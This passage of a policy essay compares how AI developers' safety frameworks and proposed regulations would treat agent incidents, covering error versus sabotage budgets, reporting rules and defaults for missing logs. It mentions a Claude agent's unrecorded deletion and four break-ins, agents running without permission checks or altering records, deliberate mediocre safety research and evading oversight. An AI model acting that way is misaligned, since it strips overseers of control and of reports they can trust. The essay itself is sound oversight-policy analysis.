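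OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly set thresholds based on what a model can do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches "High" or "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. To show that its safeguards against a misaligned model suffice, OpenAI can argue that the model can't act autonomously, that it reliably follows instructions or good values, or that oversight would catch it.

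Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) includes an exploratory threshold for misalignment. A model reaches it when it is so good at understanding its situation and evading basic oversight that, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. The developer therefore has to rule out the risk, and nobody has to show that the model wants to undermine control. The threshold offers little protection against accidental errors, because an agent can make a mistake such as misreading a file path without being able to evade oversight.

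The four frameworks would treat the unrecorded deletion quite differently:

| Company | Sets a failure rate? | Needs a finding of intent? | The unrecorded deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | Partly, to exclude honest mistakes | Counts towards misalignment risk only if someone decides it was not an honest mistake |
| xAI | Yes, for lying | Yes, a lie must contradict the model's belief | Has no effect on the score |
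| OpenAI | No | No | Could show that the safeguards were inadequate |
| Google DeepMind | No | No | Matters mainly if it shows an ability to evade oversight |

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has suggested a much stricter limit of around one in 100 million per year for the risk of human extinction from a developer's systems. He argues that governments should make developers show that their systems are below a fixed limit, as regulators do for meltdowns at nuclear plants. The limit would cover both errors and attempts, since extinction is equally bad either way.

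A rough calculation shows how demanding this is. In its April update, Anthropic gave as an example of a very large effect a 50% increase in the likelihood of a global catastrophe. Suppose that the catastrophe is extinction and that its probability is otherwise 1% a year. Sabotage with that effect would add half a percentage point. To stay under Russell's ceiling, the chance of such sabotage in a year would have to be below

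10⁻⁸ ÷ 0.005 = 2 × 10⁻⁶,

or one in 500,000. By the rule of three, demonstrating this from experience would take 1.5 million years of use without sabotage. A developer would have to rely on an argument about how the system works, and nobody yet knows how to make such an argument for a language model.

Russell regards that as a reason not to build such systems until somebody does. The main objection is that developers would produce a number anyway, by multiplying guesses until the answer was small enough. Russell has also proposed red lines, such as a ban on AI systems that copy themselves or break into other computers without permission. Red lines are easier to enforce because an inspector can observe the conduct, and they would have caught all four Claude incidents.

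### Separate budgets for errors and attempts

None of these laws and frameworks divides the allowed risk as Barrett and colleagues did for RobotCorp, with one limit for mistakes and another for scheming. With separate limits, a developer could use tests to show that errors are rare enough, and support the limit on deliberate attempts with evidence about the model's goals and from efforts to defeat its safeguards. A confirmed attempt would mean that this evidence was wrong, so a regulator could suspend the system after a single attempt and still keep the limit on errors.

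The main objection is that separate budgets make the label valuable. A company that may have 20 errors a quarter but no attempts has every reason to call a doubtful event an error. Suppose it has five such events, each with a 17% chance of having been deliberate. All five fit easily into the error budget, yet if they are independent, the chance that at least one was deliberate is

1 − 0.83⁵ ≈ 61%.

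A regulator could limit this by counting an unresolved event in full against the error budget and also adding the probability that it was deliberate to a running estimate of attempts. The total would be somewhat too high, but no unresolved event would be left out of either budget. The company should not estimate the probability itself.

### Reporting what the agent did

A reporting rule can avoid the question of motive by requiring a report whenever an agent in a sensitive setting deletes something outside its task, runs without its permission checks, alters its own records or enters an outside system without permission. Under such a rule, Anthropic would have had to report the deleted jobs and the four break-ins as soon as it found them. The EU's rules already require reports of serious harm regardless of motive, but an agent's conduct can be worth reporting even when nobody has been hurt.

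The obvious drawback of such a rule is the number of reports it would produce. According to rud.is, Anthropic's monitoring of its internal use passes about 50 records a week to human reviewers, and Mowshowitz notes that a filter has already cut false alarms by a factor of about 185. If Anthropic reported only those 50, a regulator would receive about 2,600 reports a year from one company, most of them probably harmless, and could miss the important ones. The rule would therefore need to cover only systems whose failure could be catastrophic, and require brief summaries of minor events and full reports of the rest.

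Such a rule would also miss sabotage that involves no unusual conduct. A model that deliberately does mediocre safety research doesn't exceed its permissions or delete files. California's provision on deceptive techniques would still be useful in such cases, as an addition to a rule about conduct.

### A default for missing evidence

Rules also need to specify what happens when nobody can tell an error from an attempt. Most of the laws and frameworks here leave this open, which in practice favours calling the event an error and so rewards poor record-keeping. If Anthropic had logged the sub-agent's work, the log might have confirmed a mistake or revealed something worse. Without a log, the event is treated as a mistake because there is no evidence to contradict that explanation.

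For actions that could be catastrophic, a better default would be to restrict the system as if the event had been an attempt until the developer produces evidence of an error. That evidence could be a complete log or a rerun in which correcting one false belief reliably stops the action. Similarly, when a party destroys evidence it had a duty to keep, a court may let the jury infer that the evidence was unfavourable.

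The strongest objection is that this default would punish many honest mistakes. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 potentially serious errors a year and it fails to log 10% of its use. It would face about 100 presumed attempts, perhaps none of them real, and it might respond by looking less hard for incidents. The default should therefore trigger temporary restrictions without any finding of blame, and the penalty for hiding an incident should be much heavier than the consequences of reporting one. The company could also reduce the 100 presumed attempts to about ten by logging 99% of its use.
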